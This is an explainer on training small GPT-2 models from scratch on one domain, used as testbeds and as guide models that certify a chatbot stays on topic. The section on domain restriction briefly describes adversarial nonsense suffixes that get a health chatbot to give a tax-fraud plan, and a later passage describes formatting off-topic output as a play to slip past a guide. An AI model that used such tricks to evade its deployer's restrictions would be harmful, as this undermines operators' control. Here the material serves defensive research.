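# Small GPT-2 models trained from scratch on one domain as a testbed for language model behaviour

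## Why researchers train small models on a single domain

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Most language models in use today were trained on huge mixed collections of web pages, books and code. A single-domain model is trained on only one kind of text, such as Shakespeare's plays, newsgroup posts about computing or answers to medical questions. Researchers often build one by scaling down the design of GPT-2, a model OpenAI announced in 2019, and training it from scratch. These models produce poor text by current standards, but they are useful because the researcher has all the training data on disk and can check what is in it.

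### What a language model computes

Models handle text as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a character, a word or a piece of a word. Shakespeare split into characters needs a vocabulary of about 65 tokens, compared with about 50,000 for the word pieces that large models use, according to *Character-Level Language Modeling*, a chapter of university course notes. The model uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To generate text, a program draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

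The same probabilities can score a text that already exists, and much of the work with single-domain models depends on this. Take the three tokens "the patient slept". Suppose a model gives "the" a probability of 0.2 as an opening, "patient" 0.05 after "the", and "slept" 0.1 after "the patient". The likelihood of the whole text is the product, 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.001. For a text y of N tokens the rule is

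P(y) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(y_N | y₁, …, y_N₋₁)

where the upright bar means "given". If the text is a reply to a prompt, the prompt joins the material to the right of every bar. Each further token multiplies the likelihood by a number no greater than one, so a long text has a minute likelihood even when there is nothing odd about it. For that reason researchers usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

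Loss is the average, over all tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each one. For "the patient slept" it is −ln(0.001)/3, or about 2.30. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here exactly 10, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both, but the comparison is valid only between models that split text in the same way. In *MiniGPT* (2026), a small character-level model reached a loss of 1.478 on Shakespeare held back from training, a perplexity of about 4.4. That does not make it better than a model with a perplexity of 20 over whole words, because predicting the next character is much easier than predicting the next word.

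Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers inside it, which the program first sets to random values (random initialisation). *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Karpathy, 2015) illustrates this with the word "hello". The network has to predict "e" after "h", "l" after "he", "l" after "hel" and "o" after "hell". After "h", its raw scores are 4.1 for "o" and 2.2 for the correct "e", or probabilities of about 84% and 13%. A procedure called backpropagation calculates which way to move each weight to raise the score for "e". The program moves every weight a tiny amount in that direction, after which the score might be 2.3, and then repeats the process over the rest of the text, many times.

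Developers of commercial models first run this procedure on a vast, broad body of text, a stage called pre-training. Fine-tuning continues it from the learned weights on a smaller set of texts chosen for some purpose. A company that wants a medical chatbot will almost always adapt a pre-trained model because it comes with fluent English and a great deal of general knowledge, though it also comes with whatever else it learned from the web.

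### The problem of keeping a model to its subject

*Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty using the example of a health service's chatbot for simple health questions. The chatbot declines when a user asks for help committing tax fraud, but when the user resends the request with a string of nonsense characters at the end, it supplies a five-point plan. Health answers are the chatbot's target domain, the set of texts its deployer wants it to produce, and the tax plan is out-of-domain text. Domain restriction is the problem of keeping the system within its target domain, even when a user tries to get it out.

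Operators have practical reasons to keep a specialised chatbot on topic. People who use a health chatbot as a free general assistant raise the operator's costs, and an operator with a legal duty to validate its system will struggle to do so if the system can talk about anything. The usual remedy is to train the model further so that it refuses off-topic requests. Attackers keep finding ways around this training, including some nonsense strings that work on many different requests, so users can share them. Emde and colleagues point out that such attacks can recover information that the refusal training suppressed but did not remove.

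That last point makes domain restriction awkward to study in a pre-trained model. If a team fine-tunes one on medical answers and it no longer discusses tax, the fine-tuning may have erased what the model had learned about tax or only suppressed it. If the model handles a strange question surprisingly well, it may have generalised from the medical answers, or the question may have been on some web page in the pre-training data. Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *LittleLearner* that when earlier exposure is unknown, a researcher can hardly tell whether a method has given the model a new capability or drawn out one it already had.

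Researchers usually do not know what text a model was exposed to in training. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages but did not release the dataset, and three months later it published only a subset. Later industry models are no more open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their main models. The average was about 41 out of 100. Training data was among the most opaque topics, and no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported.

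Even if developers disclosed their training data, the collections would be too large for anyone to read. Li and colleagues wanted to sort FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages, by school grade. They estimated that labelling all of it with a commercial language model would cost about $46 million, so they labelled part of it and trained cheaper classifiers to label the rest.

*Memory Dial* (2026), a study of memorisation, shows the effect on experiments. For the smaller models, the experimenters assembled the training text themselves and left out the benchmark questions, so they could tell which examples were new relative to that text. Their larger models started from published weights, so they could only warn that the original training data might have contained the benchmark questions. Strictly, the same doubt applies to any of the smaller models that started from existing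 weights rather than random initialisation.

### What training from scratch on one domain offers

A network that starts from random weights and trains only on Shakespeare's plays cannot have learned about taxes from any other text. Shakespeare does mention taxes, and a text search will find every mention. The probability the model gives to a modern sentence about tax returns must therefore come from those passages, from Shakespeare's English in general, or from the way the network itself works.

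When a training set has billions of tokens, a researcher knows what is in it only as well as the filters work. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model only on text from 1700 to 1913 and had to remove library stamps, catalogue numbers and web addresses that had been added to the scans later. They report that another team's model, with a cutoff of 1930, could correctly name the US president of 1936. A file of plays that fits in a megabyte is small enough for one person to check in full.

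Small models are also cheap to train. In *Different Corpora, Different Skills?*, Vaira, Chavales and Nugues (2026) trained pairs of small models, one on the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the other on a mixture heavy in dialogue and child-directed speech. Their simplest model took less than an hour to train on 10 million words with a single graphics processor, so they could run everything twice with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in a run). On a test of keeping track of objects as they move between boxes, the *Britannica* version of this model led by 3 percentage points with one seed and trailed by 6.5 with the other. With only one run, they would have missed that the result depended on the seed. Two runs is still a very small number, as Vaira and colleagues acknowledge, but few people can afford to train a large model even twice.

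The third reason is that researchers can retrain a model with one thing changed. Li and colleagues trained a model only on elementary-school material, then trained a control model with the same recipe on unfiltered text. When the first model failed at questions above its grade level and the control did not, they could attribute the difference to the data. Changing exactly one thing is hard, though. Vaira and colleagues matched their two collections by number of words, but the dialogue mixture was still about 1.37 times as long in tokens, so its models had more training. They had to run a further control to show that their main contrast held when the amount of training was equal.

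The drawback of these models is that they are weak. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026), which uses GPT-2-style models to study the language that children hear, warns that such models are not cognitive models of children and that its conclusions hold for the models and data sizes tested. Similar caution applies to treating a small model trained on Shakespeare as a miniature commercial chatbot. Researchers can control its training data, but they need separate evidence to show that it behaves like a much larger model.

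### From a Shakespeare generator to a research tool

The practice owes much to Andrej Karpathy, who was at Stanford when he published the essay with the "hello" example in May 2015. He put all of Shakespeare's works into one file and trained a recurrent network on it, character by character, for a few hours. (A recurrent network is an older design that takes in text one token at a time and updates an internal state as it goes.) The network produced speakers' names, line breaks and plausible Elizabethan phrases, but the text made very little sense. The essay was partly for fun, and it came with code so that readers could try their own texts. Within weeks, *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (Karpathy, Johnson and Li, 2015) used character-level models as "an interpretable testbed" to find out where the strengths and limits of recurrent networks come from.

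GPT-2 appeared in February 2019 and weakened the usual reason for training on one domain. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports that the broadly trained model beat models trained specifically on Wikipedia, news or books on their own datasets. On one standard set of Wikipedia text, its perplexity was 18.34, compared with the previous record of 39.14. Someone who only wanted the best model of news or encyclopedia prose now had good reason to train on everything. The scientific reasons for narrow training still held, and GPT-2 gave researchers a standard design for it.

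Karpathy then made the design easy to run. His nanoGPT trains GPT-style models in about 600 lines of Python (Willison, 2023). One of its configuration files, *train_shakespeare_char.py*, sets up a miniature Shakespeare model, described in a comment as "good for debugging and playing on macbooks". Larger models have also become cheaper to train. By Karpathy's figures (quoted in Willison, 2026), OpenAI's original GPT-2 run cost about $43,000 in 2019, and a broadly trained model of the same standard now takes about three hours and $73.

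By 2026, researchers routinely used the one-megabyte Shakespeare file for experiments. *Tucker Attention* (2026) uses it to test a change to the GPT-2 design, and *Mirror Descent at the Edge of Stability* (2026) uses it to study how training behaves. Any small, familiar text would have worked for these two papers, whereas the choice of text is the subject of the experiment by Vaira and colleagues.

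Emde and colleagues used single-domain models as components of a larger system. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on Shakespeare, computing news and medical answers, and used each as a guide model, whose likelihoods help to decide whether a much larger model's response belongs to the target domain. Vaira and colleagues instead study the single-domain model itself, which is informative about large models only if they behave in the same way. A guide model does not have to resemble the larger model, and it is useful because it has not learned other subjects. Emde and colleagues argue that it can even be bad at answering medical questions, as long as it gives medical answers clearly higher probabilities than it gives to the texts the deployer wants to keep out.

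## The GPT-2 design at small scale

GPT-2 is a transformer, a type of network that represents each token in a text as a list of numbers (a vector) and updates those vectors over a series of layers. The combined size of the layers depends mostly on how many there are and on the width, which is the length of each vector. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers and a width of 768. The guide model that Emde and colleagues trained on Shakespeare has the same parts, but with 4 layers and a width of 128.

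### From a token to a probability

Suppose the text so far is "the patient", each word is one token, and the model has to give a probability for "slept". The model first looks up each token in an embedding table, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. A second table holds one vector for every position in the text. The model adds each token's vector to the vector for its position, so "patient" starts out with a different vector in second place than in tenth.

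The vectors then pass through the layers, usually called blocks. Each block has two parts, and the first, causal self-attention, is the only place where information moves from one token to another. The block multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update "patient", it multiplies the query for "patient" with the key of each token so far, number by number, and adds up the results (a dot product). It divides each total by the square root of the key's length, then converts these scores into weights that sum to one. With scores of 1 for "the" and 2 for "patient", the weights are about 0.27 and 0.73. The output is the average of the two values with those weights. For the token at position i,

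output_i = Σ a_ij v_j, with a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

where q, k and v are the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and both sums run only over positions up to i. That last restriction is what "causal" means. Without it, the model could simply copy the next token during training instead of learning to predict it. GPT-2 runs several of these calculations side by side, each called a head, and a fourth matrix combines their outputs.

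The second part of the block, the feed-forward layer, processes each token separately. It expands each token's vector to four times its width, applies a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones to nearly zero, and shrinks the result back to the original width.

Each part adds its output to the token's vector instead of replacing it (a residual connection), so the vector is a running total of the original embedding and all later outputs. Before each part, layer normalisation rescales a copy of the vector to a standard size, which keeps the calculations stable as the total grows.

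After the last block, the model normalises the vector for "patient" once more and takes its dot product with every row of the embedding table. This gives one score per token in the vocabulary, and the model converts the scores into probabilities, including the one for "slept". GPT-2 uses the same embedding table for input and output, which is called tying the embeddings.

In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) measured what the attention and feed-forward layers each contribute to predictions in 12-layer models trained on web text. Attention moved information between tokens but contributed almost nothing directly to the score of the predicted token. Nearly all of that score came from the last few feed-forward layers. The token that the model finally ranked first reached first place and stayed there from about layer 9 on average, but in 39% of cases this happened only at the last layer. These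 contributions may well be distributed differently in a 4-layer model.

### Random weights and random seeds

Tran and Dang (2026), in *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack*, give the usual GPT-2 recipe for initializing the matrices and embedding tables. The program draws the values from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02. For the matrices that write into the running total, it divides the standard deviation by √(2L), where L is the number of layers, which gives about 0.004 for 12 layers. Each layer adds to the total twice, so without this correction the total would vary more in deeper networks.

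Before training, a model gives every token nearly the same probability, so its loss is close to the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size. That is about 4.2 for a vocabulary of 65 characters and 12.5 for one of 256,000 tokens.

A new random seed gives the model different initial weights and usually changes the order of the training texts. The resulting models are usually about equally good. *PolyPythias* (2025), which compares ten seeds at each of five model sizes, found training largely stable, with some exceptions. Oskin trained nine models with GPT-2's smallest layout, identical except for the seed, and only five were usable. Those five had perplexities between 19.0 and 19.65, while the other four ranged from 21.6 to 39.5. Oskin attributes the high failure rate to the absence of common stabilising techniques. Each update also used only about 33,000 tokens, compared with 525,000 in Tran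 and Dang's run, which may have made training more erratic. Small GPT-2 runs should not be expected to fail this often, but a researcher who trains only one model could get a poor one from an unlucky seed without knowing it.

Seeds also matter when every run succeeds, as Vaira and colleagues found with their *Britannica* models. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether training first on artificial data helps a model with 3 billion parameters (weights). This produced large gains on two standard benchmarks with all three seeds, but its effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points depending on the seed.

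In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, Wang and Ma (2026) trained GPT-2 on ordinary and artificially altered English, with one run for each version. They acknowledge that this rules out formal statistical inference and recommend at least five seeds. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) repeated each of four settings ten times with a 4-layer GPT-2, and a complete experiment took 30 to 40 minutes.

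### Where the parameters are

Nearly all the parameters are in the blocks or the embedding table. Attention needs four matrices of width × width in each block. The feed-forward layer has two matrices, each four times that size, which brings the block to 12 × width². The embedding table has one row for each token in the vocabulary. So

parameters ≈ 12 × layers × width² + vocabulary × width

The position table and some smaller items add a few more parameters. For GPT-2 small, the first term is 12 × 12 × 768² = 84,934,656, which matches the number Oskin reports for the blocks. The token and position tables hold another 40,170,240 parameters, about a third of the total.

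Nearly all of the Shakespeare guide's 33.7 million parameters are in its embedding table. Emde and colleagues gave it the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) of Gemma 2, the Google model whose responses the guide was to judge. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the embedding table takes 256,000 × 128, or 32.8 million parameters. The guide's total is roughly a quarter of GPT-2 small's, but its blocks have only 12 × 4 × 128², or fewer than 0.8 million.

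The guide for computing news has the same vocabulary but 6 layers and a width of 384. nanoGPT's character-level model, configured in *train_shakespeare_char.py*, has the same number of layers and the same width. That model has 10.65 million parameters, excluding the position table, according to sosier's *nanoGPT* model card.

| Model | Layers | Width | Vocabulary | Blocks | Token embeddings | Reported total |
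|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare guide | 4 | 128 | 256,000 | 0.8M | 32.8M | 33.7M |
| Computing news guide | 6 | 384 | 256,000 | 10.6M | 98.3M | 109.3M |
| nanoGPT character model | 6 | 384 | 65 | 10.6M | 0.02M | 10.65M |
| GPT-2 small (Oskin) | 12 | 768 | 50,257 | 84.9M | 38.6M | 125.1M |

The computing news guide has nearly as many parameters in total as GPT-2 small, but its blocks are an eighth of the size. The character model has the smallest total in the table, yet its blocks are more than 13 times as large as those of the Shakespeare guide. For the medical guide, Emde and colleagues give only a total of 184 million parameters. That would fit a model with GPT-2 small's blocks and the vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens used by Llama 3, the model the guide was paired with. If so, its blocks are far larger than those of the other two guides.

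The parameters in the embedding table are of some use, but the model looks up only one row for each input token, and a one-megabyte file of plays contains only a small fraction of Gemma's 256,000 tokens. Training can lower the probability of the rest, but it has no examples of how they are used. So a larger parameter count does not necessarily make a better model. The *Model Card — shakespeare-nanogpt-3 (v3)* compares a model of 11.0 million parameters, which has its own vocabulary of 1,024 tokens, with one of 29.9 million that uses GPT-2's vocabulary. The small model's loss was 1.831 bits per character and the large one's was 1.843. This measure is comparable across tokenizers, and the card puts the difference within the noise of a single seed. The gap in size is almost exactly what the formula gives for the change of vocabulary at a width of 384.

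The problem fades in large models because the number of parameters in the blocks grows with the square of the width, while the number in the token table grows only in proportion to it. *How does GPT-3 spend its 175B parameters?* counts parameters in the same way for GPT-3, which has 96 layers and a width of 12,288. By the formula, its blocks have about 174 billion parameters and its token table 0.6 billion. For small models with a borrowed tokenizer, claims about how size affects memorisation, or how well a guide model works, should be based on the size of the blocks as well as the total.

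### What a borrowed tokenizer brings with it

A borrowed tokenizer also brings in some information from outside the domain. GPT-2's tokenizer, like many others, was built with byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a body of text into a new token. The vocabulary is therefore a rough record of what was common in that text. *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?* (2026) explains that frequent pairs merge earlier, so the order of the vocabulary is also informative. Hayase and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, used the merges to estimate the proportions of different kinds of text in the tokenizer's training data.

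OpenAI's tokenizers contain the token "davidjl", which *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) traces to a Reddit user's data. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) finds that rare tokens reveal the most about whether a particular dataset was used, because common strings become tokens either way.

For the Shakespeare guide, the effect is modest. Gemma's vocabulary very probably has a single token for "software", so the guide can treat a word Shakespeare never used as one unit. But that token's vector starts out random, and nothing in the plays connects it with computers. The tokenizer reflects only that the string is common in some other text, not what it means or which words tend to follow it. The weights are therefore trained from scratch, but the vocabulary is not. The borrowed vocabulary can still affect the scores, since a modern word may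 be scored as one unlikely token instead of several fragments that are each less unlikely.

Researchers can keep outside information out of the vocabulary by using single characters or by building the tokenizer from the training text. *Baby Scale* (2026) built a separate tokenizer for each collection of child-directed speech. Borrowing a tokenizer is practical for a guide model, however, because Gemma produces its responses as Gemma tokens, and a shared vocabulary lets both models score exactly the same sequence. For a toy experiment on sorting numbers and letters, Emde and colleagues made their own 360-token vocabulary, but they still built it from both in-domain and out-of-domain examples because the tokenizers of large models come from general data.

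### Why researchers still use a 2019 design

Tran and Dang say GPT-2 small has become a common reference point because it can be trained on a modest budget and is documented well enough for results to be checked. They had written their own training software, and they tested it before training by comparing its calculations with published values from llm.c, Karpathy's reimplementation of GPT-2 training. Their finished model reached a loss of 3.26 on held-back text, against a published 3.29.

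Training a model at this scale costs little. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes a full run on 10 billion tokens of web text. Emde and colleagues trained their medical guide in about two hours on eight high-end processors. They chose not to test larger guides partly because a practitioner with limited resources would be unlikely to have them.

A fixed baseline also makes small improvements measurable. In the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, entrants try to reach a loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), AI agents made about 10,000 runs in a branch of the contest that counts training steps and allows changes mainly to the optimiser, the rule for updating the weights. They lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. This 2% improvement would be hard to interpret if everyone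 started from a different model.

Wang and Ma compare GPT-2 small to the guinea pigs and white mice used in biology. They argue that a much stronger model might learn even an unnatural language through sheer memory, which would hide the preference they want to observe. This is a reasonable argument for using a weak model. They also say that results from GPT-2 can easily be transferred to most large language models because its architecture is representative, but that claim still needs testing.

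Current models differ from GPT-2 in many details. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists changes that competitors had adopted by 2025, including rotary position embeddings, which encode position by rotating the queries and keys, and a different function in the feed-forward layer. According to the documentation page *GPT model*, nanochat, the successor to nanoGPT, has separate tables for input and output, so the vocabulary term in the parameter formula counts twice. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, calls the speedrun a "fascinating model organism" for studying algorithmic progress but warns that it does not capture effects that depend on scale.

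The low cost of training also depends partly on changes to the design. Speedrun competitors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 2 minutes 20 seconds partly by changing the design, and Karpathy's $73 run, quoted by Willison, relies on many of the same improvements. A researcher who wants results comparable with earlier GPT-2 experiments must give up some of those savings.

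## The corpora and what training on them involves

Emde and colleagues trained guide models on four text corpora: Shakespeare's plays, newsgroup posts about computing, medical questions and answers, and an artificial set of sorting exercises. Some of these represent a real target domain better than others, and the researchers altered most of the text before training on it.

### The four corpora

TinyShakespeare, the one-megabyte file that Karpathy's code made popular, has 1,115,394 characters. The *Dataset Card for "tiny_shakespeare"* describes it as 40,000 lines from a variety of Shakespeare's plays. The file holds about a quarter of the complete works, which Karpathy lists as 4.6 megabytes on his *char-rnn* page.

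Shakespeare's plays are an unusually clearly defined domain because the set is fixed and almost every sentence differs from modern English. This makes it easier to tell in-domain from out-of-domain text than it is for most deployers. A health service, for example, might need to separate medical advice from advertisements for diet products, both written in modern English. Emde and colleagues took most of their out-of-domain text from film reviews and a language-understanding benchmark, then made the test harder by adding an old Bible text, which is linguistically close to Shakespeare.

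The file also provides little test data. In the version on the dataset card, the test set has 55,780 characters. At about three characters per token, that is roughly 70 non-overlapping passages of 256 tokens, the length Emde and colleagues used. If they tested on non-overlapping passages from this split, each passage accounts for more than a percentage point of any error rate.

20 Newsgroups (Lang, 1995) is a collection of posts to public discussion groups on Usenet, an early internet forum system, so the "computer science news" in the domain-certification experiments is mostly people asking and answering questions, not journalism. Emde and colleagues trained the guide on the computing groups and treated the other groups as out-of-domain, along with the outside texts from the Shakespeare experiment. Separating the newsgroups is closer to a realistic case, because similar people wrote all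 the posts in similar English and the main difference is the subject. But each label records only the group where someone posted, which may not match the post's subject. The for-sale group, for instance, carried advertisements for computer parts. When a guide appears to misclassify a post, the label may be wrong.

PubMedQA (Jin and colleagues, 2019) has about 200,000 question-answer pairs for training and 1,000 for testing. The pairs come from abstracts of biomedical papers, so they read like research literature rather than a conversation with a patient. Emde and colleagues saw the effect of this when they tried questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, in subjects such as anatomy, nutrition and virology. The guide gave many of the correct answers likelihoods similar to those of PubMedQA answers, but a long tail scored like the out-of-domain text, and the system rejected many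 of these. They expect that training on exam-style pairs would help. PubMedQA represents one way of writing about medicine reasonably well, but a deployer whose users write differently would need other text.

The out-of-domain text for the medical experiment came from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. Emde and colleagues had to filter it by hand, excluding articles on subjects such as asthma, pharmacy and the Black Death, and removing answers that were not clearly off-topic. "10 million people every year" might answer a question about geography, but it could equally describe how common a disease is.

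Emde and colleagues built CharTask, the fourth corpus, to avoid such doubts. Each example is a string such as 536SRAE356, made up of a random sequence, four capital letters and a result. The first capital letter gives the task: S means sort, R means sort in reverse, A means add one to each item and E means separate even from odd. The other three letters follow in random order, so that the training data for a single task still includes all four. Some sequences contain only whole numbers, while others also contain lower-case letters. Four tasks and two kinds of sequence make eight possible domains, and they chose the sorting of whole numbers as the target.

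A short program can decide whether any complete CharTask string belongs to the target domain, which is impossible for medicine or computing. The researchers can also generate unlimited examples, and they used one million to train the guide and four million to train the generalist, which in this experiment was another small GPT-2 trained from scratch. Membership is exact only for the whole string, however. The result 356 could come from sorting 536 or from adding one to each digit of 245, and a guide given only the response cannot identify the task. CharTask is useful for finding mistakes in a method, but it has no synonyms, changes of subject or borderline cases, so success on it is weak evidence that the method works on natural language.

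### Formatting as a false cue

A model trained on TinyShakespeare learns the layout of the file as well as its English. The original file has frequent line breaks and puts many speakers' names in capitals. Suppose a model gives a line break a probability of 90% wherever a line of verse would normally end. A film review continues without a break, so its next word can get at most 10% there, whatever the review is about. Ten such places multiply the likelihood of the review by at most 0.1¹⁰, or one ten-billionth. The model would separate Shakespeare from film reviews extremely well, but much of the separation would come from the line breaks. A user might then weaken the barrier by getting the larger model to format its tax advice as a play.

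Emde and colleagues call this kind of cue "a spurious correlation that is easily exploited by models". They removed the long runs of line breaks from TinyShakespeare and changed the names from capitals to title case, so that "ROMEO" became "Romeo". These changes made the plays look more like the other texts and made the task harder. A name still came before every speech, which is a strong sign of a play. Whether that cue is spurious depends on what the deployer means by the domain, since dialogue is part of what makes a text a play.

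The newsgroup posts needed more cleaning. Their headers can name the group, and many posts end with a signature or quote an earlier message. Emde and colleagues removed headers, footers and quotations using options built into scikit-learn, a Python library. The remaining text was still full of stray symbols and odd spacing, which made training difficult and gave the posts a distinctive look, so they had a language model tidy each post.

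Even after cleaning, a few sequences in the newsgroup and comparison data repeat the same words over and over, such as "Nanaimo British Columbia". After two or three repetitions the next word is easy to predict, so both the guide and the generalist gave these sequences the highest likelihoods of all. They are meaningless, and no attacker would want them, but they would have determined any worst-case figure. Emde and colleagues therefore replaced the maximum likelihood with the 99.99th percentile in their results for this corpus. The choice is sensible, but the reported maximum leaves out the most extreme sequences.

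Length, like layout, can make likelihoods misleading. SQuAD answers tend to be much shorter than PubMedQA answers, so a short answer about geography can have a higher likelihood than a long medical one. To check the effect, Emde and colleagues resampled both sets so that their length distributions matched, between 15 and 38 tokens. Only 67% of the PubMedQA answers and 58% of the SQuAD answers fell within that range.

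### Where a general model touched the data

In two of the four experiments, text from a general model entered the supposedly closed training data.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a pre-trained model from Meta, tidied the newsgroup posts. It was instructed to keep the words and their order, repair spacing and punctuation, and remove email addresses and strings that are not human language. Emde and colleagues searched the results for words and phrases from the instructions and found none. That search would catch a reply such as "Here is the cleaned text" but would miss a corrected spelling or a smoother phrase. Such edits probably added very little information about other subjects. The greater concern is that the cleaning may have introduced a new false cue. For example, if Llama tidied the posts but not the film reviews, its punctuation would distinguish the two groups.

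The medical guide was exposed to much more text from a general model. Emde and colleagues first trained it on PubMedQA for 50 passes. They then had Llama-3-8B answer 100,000 of the PubMedQA questions and trained the guide on those answers for another 50 passes. This makes sense in a working system, because the guide has to judge Llama's answers and would reject many good ones if it had learned only the style of research abstracts. The second stage left out the questions because the guide scores a response without its prompt.

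Using Llama's answers means that the training data no longer comes purely from PubMedQA. Llama learned from a vast general collection, and its answers may contain facts, phrases or digressions that appear nowhere in the medical corpus. The researchers still have every answer on disk and can search them for "tax", but they cannot say that the guide's behaviour comes only from PubMedQA and its own design. That matters little for building a working filter, but more for finding out what a model can learn from medical text alone. The Shakespeare guide is better suited to such questions because its only link to a general model is the borrowed tokenizer.

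### Many passes over little text

nanoGPT's character-level model trains on 90% of TinyShakespeare, about a million characters. By the settings in *train_shakespeare_char.py*, each training step uses 64 passages of 256 characters, so 61 steps cover as much text as the whole training set. One pass like this, called an epoch, is far too little for a model that starts from random weights. The full run has 5,000 steps, or about 82 passes. The guide models also trained on the same text many times:

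| Model | Steps | Passes over the data | Highest learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare guide | 2,400 | 300 scheduled | 0.0003 |
| Computing news guide | 320 | 100 scheduled | 0.0003 |
| CharTask guide | 2,048 | 40 scheduled | 0.005 |
| Medical guide | – | 50 on PubMedQA, then 50 on Llama's answers | 0.0001 |
| nanoGPT character model | 5,000 | about 82 | 0.001 |

The learning rate controls how far each step moves the weights. For the Shakespeare guide, Emde and colleagues raised it over the first 300 steps and then lowered it along a cosine curve, which helps training start and finish smoothly.

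The guides may not have completed all the scheduled passes. For Shakespeare, 2,400 steps over 300 passes means eight steps per pass, which is plausible for such a small file. The computing guide's 320 steps are harder to reconcile with its 100 scheduled passes. Emde and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma on the computing posts, with 1,536 steps scheduled for 32 passes, or 48 steps per pass. If each of the guide's steps used the same amount of text, 320 steps would cover fewer than seven passes. Its steps may have used much more text, or the researchers may have stopped training early.

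Repeated training on the same text leads to overfitting: the model gets better at predicting its training text but worse at predicting new text from the same source. Researchers detect this by holding back some text, the validation set, and measuring the loss on it during training. *MiniGPT* gives a clear example, using a 10.77-million-parameter model with nearly the same settings as nanoGPT's:

| Step | Approximate passes | Training loss | Validation loss |
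|---|---|---|---|
| 1,750 | 29 | 1.0990 | 1.4780 |
| 5,000 | 82 | 0.6105 | 1.7055 |

By the end of the run, the model's perplexity was about 1.8 on the training text and 5.5 on the validation text. It had lost most of the benefit of its larger size by then, and its validation loss was barely lower than the 1.7236 that a model with a thirteenth of the parameters reached after about 12 passes.

The usual remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the weights from when validation loss was lowest. Karpathy's configuration file includes the comment "we expect to overfit on this small dataset", and the program saves the model only when validation loss improves. The best validation loss for these settings is 1.4697, according to the nanoGPT documentation that sosier hosts. That figure is slightly optimistic because it is the lowest of about 20 measurements. A separate test set, not used to choose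 the weights, would give a fairer estimate.

Dropout also slows overfitting. At each training step, it sets a random share of the values inside the network to zero (20% in nanoGPT), so the network cannot rely on one particular combination of values to reproduce a passage. It is turned off when the model is in use. Dropout did not prevent overfitting in the *MiniGPT* run, which also used 20%. The nanoGPT documentation recommends no dropout for a much smaller network, with 4 layers and a width of 128. That network reached a validation loss of 1.88 after the equivalent of one and a half passes through the corpus, so it had little chance to overfit.

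A guide model that overfits may give low probabilities to new text from its own domain, and the system will then wrongly refuse good answers. Emde and colleagues suspect that their largest medical guide, which has 12 layers and a width of 768 and so matches the blocks of GPT-2 small, had begun to overfit the limited medical text. A guide with a third as many parameters did slightly better on some measures. They did not test this explanation by adding dropout or stopping training earlier, so it remains a guess.

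Repetition is useful because a model needs to see a fact many times to store it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on invented biographies, which gave details such as each person's birthday, university and employer. The models stored about 2 bits of factual information per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Models trained for 1,000 passes on one fixed biography per person stored slightly less than models trained on many rewordings, because they used some of their capacity to store the exact sentences. Allen-Zhu and Li add that earlier work found facts from such fixed texts almost impossible to use in other tasks, even when the model could recite them. A model trained 300 times on the same plays may similarly memorise much of their wording but learn little that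 applies to other passages.

### How much a small model can memorise

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much text GPT-2-style models can store. They trained models from random initialisation on sequences of random tokens. Such data has no patterns, so a model can beat chance only by memorising. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048, which means that specifying one takes log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits and a sequence of 64 takes 704 bits. A model that has stored a sequence gives it a higher likelihood, and the sequence then takes fewer bits to specify. The saving is the amount memorised. For N sequences,

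memorised bits = 704 × N + log₂ P(data)

where P(data) is the likelihood that the trained model gives to all the sequences together. Its logarithm is negative, and it reaches zero only if the model reproduces everything with certainty. As Morris and colleagues increased N, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

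The validation loss of nanoGPT gives a rough measure of how much there is to memorise in TinyShakespeare. Once the model has learned what the plays have in common, its loss on new passages averages 1.47 nats per character, or 2.12 bits (1.47 divided by ln 2). Over the corpus's 1,115,394 characters, that comes to about 2.4 million bits. This figure is probably somewhat high, because a better model of Shakespeare's English would leave less to memorise.

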